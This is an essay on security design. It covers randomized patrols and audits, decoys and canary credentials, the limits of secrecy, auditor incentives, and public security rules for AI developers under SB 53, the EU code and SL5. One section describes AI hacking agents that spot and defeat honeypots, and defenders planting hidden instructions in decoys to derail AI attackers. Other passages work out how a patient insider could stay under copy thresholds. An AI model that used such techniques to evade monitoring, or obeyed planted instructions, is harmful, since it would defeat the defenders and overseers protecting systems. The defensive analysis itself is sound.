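A guard rota that repeats every week protects a building only until someone has watched it for a week or two. The company can try harder to hide the rota, or it can design one that an observer can learn little from.

### Two doors

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. A thief who gets in through door A unseen takes goods worth 3, and one who gets in through door B takes goods worth 1. A thief who meets the guard gets nothing. If the guard always stands at A, a thief who knows this uses B and gains 1. If the guard alternates, the thief waits for a night when A is unguarded and gains 3.

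Now suppose the guard tosses two coins each evening and goes to B only if both land heads, so that he watches A with probability 3/4. The thief's expected gain is

- at door A: 3 × 1/4 = 0.75
- at door B: 1 × 3/4 = 0.75.

The thief could read this rule on the company's website and still expect to gain no more than 0.75. Any other probability would raise the expected gain at one of the doors above that. If the guard watched A only half the time, the expected gain there would be 1.5.

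The method is public, and each night's draw is the key. The draw passes most of the five tests for a good key, because only the guard has to know it and it is useless by morning. It is easy to guess, but the thief gets only one guess a night and meets the guard if that guess is wrong. If the draw leaks, the thief goes to the unguarded door and gains 1.5 on average, for that night only.

So far, the thief has faced no penalty for getting caught. If he loses an amount *c* when caught, the guard should watch A with probability (3 + c)/(4 + 2c). Once *c* is above about 1.7, a thief who knows the rule expects to lose at either door and stays at home. A thief who doesn't know it may still try, so announcing the rule can prevent some break-ins that keeping it secret would not.

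### Random checkpoints at an airport

Researchers call models of this kind security games. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker studies the defender before choosing a target. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model in August 2007, in a scheduling program called ARMOR. They had too few officers to check every road into the airport and too few dog teams to patrol all eight terminals, so ARMOR drew up random schedules for both (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*).

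In the two-door game, the guard loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, and in some other games the defender gains by doing so. Pita and colleagues give an example in which the defender earns 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 by openly committing to a coin toss, because the toss changes the attacker's best reply.

ARMOR prepares a checkpoint schedule in four steps:

1. The police enter the number of checkpoints they can staff, and any that they want to require or forbid.
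2. The program works out what each side would gain or lose for every combination of checkpoints and every possible attack. It does this separately for different types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists.
3. It calculates the probabilities that serve the police best against attackers who know them.
4. It draws a schedule at random, using those probabilities.

A random schedule might assign two checkpoints among three roads, one of which leads to little of value. If it covers the two important roads together 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent of the time, each important road has a checkpoint 85 percent of the time and the third road has one 30 percent of the time.

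Before ARMOR, the police staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it in a fixed, repeating order, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Anyone who wrote down the order could predict the next location. ARMOR's schedules were harder to learn by watching. During one shift that Pita and colleagues examined, the police never used checkpoint 4 in the first week but used it 14 percent of the time in the second.

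ARMOR's developers were not worried when television stations and *Newsweek* covered it. Taylor and colleagues write that "knowing about the system does not reduce its effectiveness", and that experts thought the publicity helped to deter attackers. The police still kept some inputs secret, including how many types of attacker they considered. That was sensible, because the inputs reveal what the police fear and most want to protect.

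### What the evaluation could not show

Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that were equally likely to go to any terminal. This comparison depends on experts having correctly estimated what each target was worth, and on attackers choosing rationally. The researchers tested the second assumption in a laboratory game about pirates guarding treasure, in which people played the attackers and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules beat equal probabilities in every version, whether the players knew the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all.

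The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one of them. But nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many the old schedule would have caught. The police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints at once, so even a clear rise in arrests would not have shown that the random schedule was responsible. Taylor and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ARMOR, acknowledged that nobody had effectively measured deterrence or the cost of using ARMOR, and that they lacked hard numbers on its effect on risk.

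Pita and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are bad at producing random sequences. A supervisor who has sent the guard to door A three nights running may feel that door B is due, and a thief who notices the habit can exploit it. Tossing a coin avoids this problem if the supervisor follows the result. ARMOR let the police override its schedule but warned them when they forced an unlikely choice or forbade a likely one.

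### When an announcement gives too much away

The guard's coin toss is designed for a thief who knows everything except the result. If the thief knows less, the guard may do better with a secret habit. Suppose the thief can't tell which door leads to the valuable goods and picks one at random. If the guard secretly stands at A every night, the thief's expected gain is 0.5, compared with 0.75 under the public rule. If the thief learns of the habit, the thief switches to B and gains 1. Secrecy therefore lowers the expected gain by 0.25 on a night when it holds and raises it by 0.25 on a night when it fails, so it is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to hold.

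Publishing the probabilities could also tell a thief what the targets are worth. A guard who watches A three times as often as B presumably thinks A is worth three times as much.

In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) made a more general version of this objection. They asked whether a defender should tell the truth about its defences, lie, or say nothing. In their model, telling the truth is best if the attacker already knows the defender's circumstances and truth is the cheapest option. Secrecy or deception can be better if the defender has private information, such as how valuable the target is or how well its defences work.

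Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended the analysis to repeated attacks. In one example, the target is worth 20 to the attacker, who doesn't know whether the defender's patrols are ordinary or twice as effective. If an attack costs 2, the attacker attacks whatever the defender discloses, and if it costs 8, the attacker never attacks. If it costs 4, a defender with the more effective patrols gains by saying nothing in the first round, because the attacker takes the silence as a sign of strength and doesn't attack that defender in the second. In another example, a defender who finds patrols expensive buys lasting equipment instead, pretends to be patrolling, and deters an attack.

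In these examples, secrecy helps only when the cost of attacking is in a middle range. Zhuang and colleagues found such cases "relatively rare" in their model and noted that real defenders are secretive much more often. They suspected that the difference arose partly because the model assumes everyone is fully rational. Real defenders may also hide things out of habit.

The attacker can have private information too. According to *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, this may significantly affect what a government gains by revealing its defences first. If the goods behind door A are worth 6 to a particular thief instead of 3, the guard's public rule leaves that thief an expected gain of 1.5. Guarding door A with probability 6/7 would have reduced it to about 0.86. An AI company could make the same mistake by guarding its newest model most closely when a rival state mainly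 wants its training code.

### Decoys that testers knew about

A decoy is a machine, file or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Security specialists call a decoy machine a honeypot. If 50 of a network's 100 machines are decoys, an intruder who tries five at random has about a 3 percent chance of avoiding them all. Knowing that half of the machines are decoys doesn't improve those odds unless the intruder can tell which ones.

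In practice, people who know about decoys might look harder for signs of them. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes how US government researchers tested this on more than 130 red teamers, professionals who break into networks to test their security. Each tester attacked an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For half of the groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told some testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

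*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results for 123 of the testers, in four groups of 28 to 35. The table compares the two groups that faced decoys.

| Measure | Not told of deception | Told of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Average alerts for a well-known attack on real machines | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average number of decoys chosen as targets in a common attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
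| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |
| Average time before first touching a decoy | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average number of decoy alarms | 12,090 | 19,668 |

In the groups without decoys, the well-known attack on real machines set off nearly four alerts per tester, whether or not the testers had heard the warning. Testers who faced decoys and knew about the deception set off the fewest of these alerts, which suggests they made the least progress. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a break-in on a real machine.

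Decoys clearly still worked on testers who had been warned that there might be some. The evidence that the warning made the decoys work better is weaker. Half as many warned testers as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count this as a sign that the warning slowed the testers down, but it could also mean that the warning made them more careful. The researchers reply that the warned testers kept setting off decoy alarms all day, so they do not seem to have learned to avoid the decoys.

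Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the tester wrote. Some testers on networks without decoys blamed their failures on deception, but the warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

The experiment lasted a day, but more than half of the testers said their usual jobs took a week or longer. Nobody was defending the network, and the testers risked nothing if caught. The warning was also vague. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers told participants specifically to expect decoys, and those participants started more slowly. Criminals with months to spare might learn to recognize such simple decoys, although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more realistic ones to work better.

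### AI attackers

Testers who hadn't heard about the decoys tended to repeat a failed attack and blame themselves or their tools. AI agents may react differently, and state hackers have begun to use them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on decoys designed to lure autonomous attackers into an isolated system, cites an October 2026 Microsoft report on a state campaign that used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX.

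*Rouxii* (2026) tested AI agents against widely used honeypots. Agents that reasoned about deception defeated the honeypots, while those that didn't, including agents running on two frameworks from other developers, failed. All the *Rouxii* agents used open-source, general-purpose models, so commercial models or models trained for hacking might behave differently.

Awareness of deception thus seems to have helped the AI agents, although it hadn't helped the human testers. One likely reason is that widely used honeypots share features that attackers can learn to recognize. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025), an overview of honeypots and language models, classifies how attackers detect honeypots. It also describes a long-standing dilemma in designing decoys. A simple imitation is safe but easy to recognize, while an intruder may be able to take over a realistic one and use it.

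Suppose an attacker has a test that recognizes 90 percent of decoys and wrongly rejects 10 percent of real machines. On the network with 50 of each, only one in ten of the machines that pass the test is a decoy. The attacker's chance of trying five machines without touching a decoy rises from 3 percent to about 59 percent. If the same test works on every network that uses the product, the company has to change how the decoys look, because moving them won't help.

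Some defenders hide instructions in their decoys to confuse AI attackers. A system called Mantis does this to derail an attack or strike back, according to *Optional Traps* (2026). The trick may stop working once attackers train their agents to ignore such instructions, so it relies on obscurity. *Optional Traps* instead tests ordinary fake assets and a canary credential, a password that nobody has an honest reason to use. If a thief steals a list of ten passwords, nine of them canaries, the first one tried has a 90 percent chance of setting off an alarm, even if the thief knows how the list works.

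*Optional Traps* also compares the network with decoys to an equally well-secured network without them. A company that installs decoys may fix real weaknesses at the same time, and without this comparison nobody can tell which change stopped the attacker.

### Planted flaws

Saltzer and Schroeder described a related idea in a footnote to their 1975 paper, crediting it to a writer named Hollingsworth. Designers would secretly build in what look like exploitable mistakes and have monitors watch for anyone who tries to use them, which might give early warning of an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder found the suggestion interesting but said it belonged to counterintelligence, which was outside their paper's scope.

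Planting flaws fits awkwardly with open design, because reviewers who read the published code would find them. A company could plant them in its site details instead, for example by running a server that seems to have missed a security update. It could then admit that some of its apparent weaknesses are traps without saying which. Each trap must lead nowhere useful, or the company has added a real weakness. Honest engineers will also try to repair the traps, so the company has to tell a few of them which weaknesses are fake or accept that its own staff will sometimes set off the alarm.

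Insiders are the hardest people to fool with decoys. Suppose a company stores four one-terabyte files that look like model weights, only one of them real. At an outgoing limit of 1 megabit a second, each file takes 93 days to copy, so an outsider who copied them in random order would need about 230 days on average to get the real one. But an engineer who works with the model every day knows which file the servers load. An intruder who watches the servers for long enough can find out too, so the company has to make the decoys look used. Pavlovic's argument that a defender should watch for intruders after they get in therefore applies mainly to intruders who have just arrived.

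### Thresholds and staff time

Alarm thresholds are harder to randomize than guards. Suppose an alarm goes off when anyone copies more than 10 gigabytes in a day. An employee who knows this can copy 9.9 gigabytes a day and have a terabyte in 102 days. The company could instead draw a random threshold between 5 and 15 gigabytes for each person each day. Someone who copies 9.9 gigabytes would then set off the alarm about half the time. But a patient thief can copy 4.9 gigabytes a day without ever setting it off, and finish in 205 days. If 100 honest employees each copy 8 gigabytes a day, about 30 of them will set off the alarm every day. The random threshold slows the thief no more than a fixed threshold of 5 gigabytes would, although it causes fewer false alarms.

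Random audits work better because they can cover transfers of every size. If the company examines a random 2 percent of transfers, it has a 98 percent chance of examining at least one of the patient thief's 205 daily transfers. Even if the auditor recognizes a theft only half the time, the chance of catching the thief is 87 percent. Stealing more slowly doesn't help, because it takes more transfers.

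Such audits take staff time. If each of the company's 1,500 employees makes two transfers a day, a 2 percent audit means examining 60 transfers. At 15 minutes each, that takes 15 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs, and a 10 percent audit would take more than nine. Random schedules can also be unpopular. Officers disliked ARMOR's first timetables for the dog teams because they were so detailed, and preferred a later version that left them some freedom.

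Decoys also add to the security team's workload. If each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of opening one by accident on a given day, an organization with 1,000 to 2,000 employees will average one or two false alarms a day, which the team has to investigate.

### What an AI developer could announce

An AI developer could publish most of its rules for audits and decoys, as long as it kept the result of each random draw secret.

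| Defence | Could announce | Should keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Guard patrols | That a random draw decides them | Tonight's draw |
| Audits of file transfers | That the company examines 2 percent of transfers of every size | Which transfers |
| Decoy machines and files | That they exist | Which ones they are, and where |
| Canary passwords | That some stored passwords are fake | Which ones |
| Alarm thresholds | That the company watches for unusual copying | The numbers |

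The company should be careful about announcing audit rates for particular targets. A single rate for all transfers reveals little, but if the company discloses that it audits one project's folder five times as often as the others, a thief learns where to look. This also applies to the number of decoys. Publishing that there are 50 decoys among 100 machines might frighten an intruder off. If there are only two, an intruder who tries five machines has a 90 percent chance of missing both, so publishing the number would only reassure intruders.

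A company could also announce decoys it doesn't have. The Tularosa results give little reason to expect this to work, since the warning had no significant effect when there were no real decoys. Employees would probably find out, and might then doubt that the company carries out its audits.

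## Public standards, private site details and auditors

Saltzer and Schroeder's second reason for open design was that a sceptical user could check a system before trusting it. Anyone who doubts a published cipher can implement it and attack it. But an outsider can't check whether an AI company carries out its random audits, or whether two people approve each request for the weights. Letting everyone in to look would create a new security problem.

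Many organizations follow general requirements published by a standards body, but decide how to meet them at their own sites and keep those details private. An auditor checks the details against the requirements and tells everyone else whether the site meets the standard. Customers who trust the auditor then don't need to see details such as the guard rota.

### Rooms for classified material

The US government's rules for building rooms to hold its most sensitive intelligence are on the internet. The rules, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), come with detailed technical standards. As Thiergart and colleagues summarize them, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles speech. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the documents are in approved safes, and within 5 minutes if they are in the open.

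These times tell a burglar roughly how long he has. The rules account for this by permitting the longer time only where he must also open a safe.

The government protects each room's plans, alarm details and completed inspection checklist. An accrediting official inspects the room, and other agencies generally accept the official's approval without inspecting the room again.

Approving a room gives little assurance about the people who work in it. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a clearance and worked in an approved room. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified information from it in an online chat group. Keeping the building rules secret would not have prevented this. The Air Force's inspector general found that night staff were sometimes alone in the room and that the unit had no controls on what they printed. Some of his colleagues had noticed him looking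 at intelligence he didn't need and had not fully reported it.

### Certificate authorities

A certificate authority is an organization that vouches for websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate signed by an authority, and the browser accepts it if that authority is on the browser maker's list. Anyone who can get an authority to sign a false certificate can impersonate the bank.

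Each certificate authority publishes a certification practice statement. Most statements follow a 2003 outline with headings for physical controls, procedures and staff, which makes them easy to compare. Authorities typically disclose that two people must be present to use the signing keys and that employees' backgrounds are checked, but not the employees' names or the alarm settings. Auditors examine each authority every year and publish a short opinion. Browser makers read these opinions and can remove an authority from their lists of trusted authorities, which usually puts it out of business.

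The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar had passed its audits before an intruder broke in during the summer of 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. Fox-IT, a security company that investigated the intrusion, found that a single weak password gave access to all of the signing servers, which had no antivirus software. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July, but the public learned of it only in late August, after an Iranian user noticed a false certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

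DigiNotar's practice statement described how the company was supposed to work, so nobody could have found the weak password by reading it. The auditors could have found it but didn't. Browser makers have since rejected auditors as well as certificate authorities. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after serious problems were discovered at one of its clients, the Chinese certificate authority WoSign.

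The most useful reform, Certificate Transparency, did not depend on auditors. Engineers at Google designed this system of public logs, which list certificates as authorities issue them. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in the logs since 2018. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested, so outsiders can check what an authority issues without knowing anything about its building.

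An AI developer has no obvious equivalent, because a stolen copy of the weights doesn't appear in any public log. However, it could give an outside body a daily fingerprint of its access records. An auditor arriving in March could then tell whether anyone had altered January's entries, although the fingerprints would not reveal an access that nobody recorded.

### GitLab's handbook

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, publishes more about its own security than most businesses do. Its staff handbook has more than 2,000 pages. Much of the security material is public, including the rules for granting access, the categories of sensitive data and how to handle an incident. GitLab keeps customer data, passwords and unfixed flaws private, and normally publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after releasing the fix. It also hires auditors, whose report is available to anyone in a short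 version and to customers in full if they agree to keep it confidential.

In January 2017 a GitLab engineer deleted the company's main database by mistake. GitLab discovered that none of its five backup and replication methods was working properly, and it lost about six hours of data. The company was unusually open about its operations, but no outsider had warned it about the backups, because a description of a backup procedure doesn't show whether the backups are actually running.

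In 2020 GitLab's own security testers sent 50 employees a fake offer of a new laptop. Seventeen clicked the link, ten of those entered their passwords, and only six of the 50 reported the message. GitLab published these results as well. The public handbook didn't prevent either failure, though nothing suggests it caused them.

Publishing also exposes a company to arguments it might prefer to avoid. In 2019 GitLab discussed on a public page whether to stop hiring people who lived in China or Russia for jobs with access to customer data. The proposal drew sharp criticism from inside and outside the company. A business with private vetting rules could have adopted the same policy without anyone objecting, and some managers would consider that a good reason to keep the rules private.

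### A standard for AI developers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is writing a public standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. About 100 technical specialists from AI developers, government and data centres have taken part. The current version, 0.1, is a preliminary draft from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. They want developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

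That may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, unless something changes, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

The SL5 draft builds on NIST's public catalogue of security controls, which has blanks for each organization to fill in. The draft fills in some of them and leaves the rest to the developer.

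| Control | NIST's catalogue | SL5 draft | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies with two interlocking doors | At locations the organization chooses | At every way in or out of a "Red Zone", where protected information may be | Where the Red Zones are |
| Approval by two people | For commands the organization chooses | Especially for work on protected models and their keys | The exact commands, and who approves them |
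| Entry without an escort | For people the organization authorizes | Only for staff with the highest level of vetting, in pairs | Who those staff are, and who is on duty |

A developer could publish the first three columns without much risk and keep most of the last one private. This is Kerckhoffs's division again, except that many of the private entries, such as a building's location, are much harder to change than a key.

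The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, but the developer's chief security officer or site security manager approves the rooms instead of a government official, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearances. A sceptical customer therefore has no independent inspector to rely on. A security chief may also find it hard to fail a data centre that has just cost the company billions. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, and a later version could add outside inspectors.

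### What the law requires developers to write

California and the European Union both make large AI developers write about their security, but for different readers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must follow the framework they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

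The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer of the most advanced models sets a "Security Goal" naming the kinds of attacker it intends to stop. These must include insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. The developer then reports to the AI Office, which supervises such models, on every security measure it has taken and how the measures meet the goal.

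| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full security text | Nobody automatically | The AI Office |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What the developer may remove from the public version | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Details that would weaken its protections, and sensitive commercial information |
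| When it must report a theft of weights | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Within five days |
| Outside review of security | Not required | Required where in-house expertise is inadequate |

A company that redacts its California framework must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. An investigator could presumably demand to see the full text, but otherwise nobody outside the company can check whether a redaction hides a real secret or an embarrassing gap. The AI Office gets the full text, except for anything that national security law forbids the developer to share. But what it gets is still a report, which can be as misleading about a weak password as DigiNotar's practice statement was.

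According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version of the California bill would have required an independent audit every year from 2030, with a summary for the state's attorney general, but the legislature removed the requirement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework.

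SB 53 also requires developers to describe their security but does not require that security to be good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favors the approach of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections in the version the legislature passed. Under California's law, the attorney general can enforce each specific promise a company makes, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise little and to be vague.

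Public promises can still be useful. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a new coding model that, according to Fortune (2026), had raised unprecedented cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had to publish its rules.

The EU's provisions are stronger as written, but newer. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

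### What the developers publish

OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU. Besides the controls on weights, its two-page security chapter mentions staff screening, simulated attacks and two kinds of outside assessment. For ISO 27001 certification, an outside body examines how the company manages security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. Both are worth having, but neither is designed to show that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. The chapter doesn't say which attackers OpenAI aims to stop, although the EU code requires the company to decide this internally.

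Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights, in December 2025 to meet the California law. The company's separate risk reports give more detail about particular controls, with redactions. Google DeepMind describes its intended security mostly by reference to RAND's levels, so readers learn which attackers it has in mind but not much about how it would stop them.

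In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, criticized all three. It said OpenAI's standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether the company met it, and didn't specify which attackers were in scope. It said Google DeepMind had given no details that made its plans credible, had no accountability mechanism and called its security levels only recommendations. It also criticized Anthropic for excluding many insiders from the attackers it promised to stop, and argued that this exclusion was larger than it looked because many outside attackers can break into an insider's account. It added that Anthropic had promised protection against states at its next security level without saying how.

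None of the companies seems to have replied directly, and their changes have done more to add detail than to make them accountable. OpenAI's 2026 framework lists specific types of control and audit, which answers part of the complaint, but it still names no attackers. Google DeepMind has since raised its required level for misuse risks, and Anthropic's risk reports describe more of its controls.

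Anthropic's exclusions are arguably the most useful part of what it publishes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* stresses that describing what a system does *not* protect against matters as much as describing what it does protect against. A reader who knows that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop a sophisticated insider can decide how much that matters. Readers can't make the same judgment from OpenAI's public text, even if OpenAI's actual security is better.

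AI Lab Watch also pointed out that a company can't easily prove how secure it is. Each developer may therefore suspect its rivals are cutting corners, and hesitate to pay for expensive security that would slow it down. An examiner they all trusted could help with this, but longer policy documents probably wouldn't.

### What an auditor's approval is worth

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, by In-Uck Park and Sunoo Park, makes a mathematical case for openness that depends on enough hackers looking for flaws. An audit guarantees at least one examiner, who can see site details that the public can't. But if a company relies on the audit, much of its security depends on one team.

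Suppose that 30 percent of companies have a serious fault, that an auditor finds such a fault 70 percent of the time, and that the auditor reports what it finds with probability *h*. Sound companies always pass. The chance that a company with a clean report has a serious fault is then

0.3 × (1 − 0.7h) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.7h) + 0.7].

A clean report from a completely honest auditor reduces the chance of a fault from 30 percent to 11 percent. If the auditor reports only half of what it finds, a clean report reduces the chance only to 22 percent, and customers who don't know about the omissions will trust the company too much.

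A company can get the same result with honest auditors by hiring three and publishing only the most favourable report. If each auditor independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a fault, a faulty company gets a clean report to publish 66 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if it hires one auditor. The chance that a company with a clean report has a fault is again 22 percent. Requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would prevent this.

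There is good evidence that it matters who pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The repeat checks might work less well in security, because a company's resistance to spies is harder to measure than smoke. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund should work as well in security as it did in Gujarat.

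The EU code calls for independence and defines an independent outsider as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditing firm that earns a tenth of its income from one AI company might claim to meet this definition, but its staff would know how much money the firm would lose if the contract ended.

Auditors also learn the secrets. If 150 employees already know a company's network map, six auditors increase the number by only 4 percent. But if the same six auditors examine all the leading developers, they know every developer's map, and a foreign state would have good reason to recruit them. In 2017 the *Guardian* reported that hackers had broken into the email system of Deloitte, one of the world's largest auditing firms, through an administrator's account that required only a password. The AI Office is a similar target, because it receives the security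 reports of every developer that follows the code. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and taking no copies, but then nobody else can easily check their work.

### How much more to publish

Supporters of wider publication can point to DigiNotar, whose auditors missed weaknesses that an intruder found. They can also argue that people who can't avoid a technology deserve some way of judging it. *The Pitfalls* makes this argument about encryption and AI, which affect many people who don't understand them and have little choice about using them. Publication also makes policies easier to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, including their plans for protecting model weights, which was possible only because the companies had published them.

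The case for confidentiality is strongest for audit findings. Publishing a report that lists a company's unrepaired faults would show intruders where to attack. Companies that expect publication may also tell their auditors less, or hire auditors who write bland reports.

Developers could publish much more about the audit without revealing the findings. They could name the auditor and say who chose and paid it, which standard it used, which attackers it considered, and which buildings and systems it examined. They could also give the number of serious faults it found and how many remained unrepaired after 90 days. An intruder would learn from these numbers that there were faults, but he would have assumed that anyway. Unless the same weakness existed elsewhere, a developer could also describe each fault after repairing it, as GitLab does with flaws in its software.

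Even the fault counts could mislead customers, who might wrongly prefer a company that reports fewer faults only because its auditor is lazy. Someone with access to both companies' sites would have to compare the auditors' work. Browser makers have sometimes done this for auditors of certificate authorities by looking at the certificates those authorities issue. In Europe the AI Office could do part of that job, but California has not assigned it to anyone.
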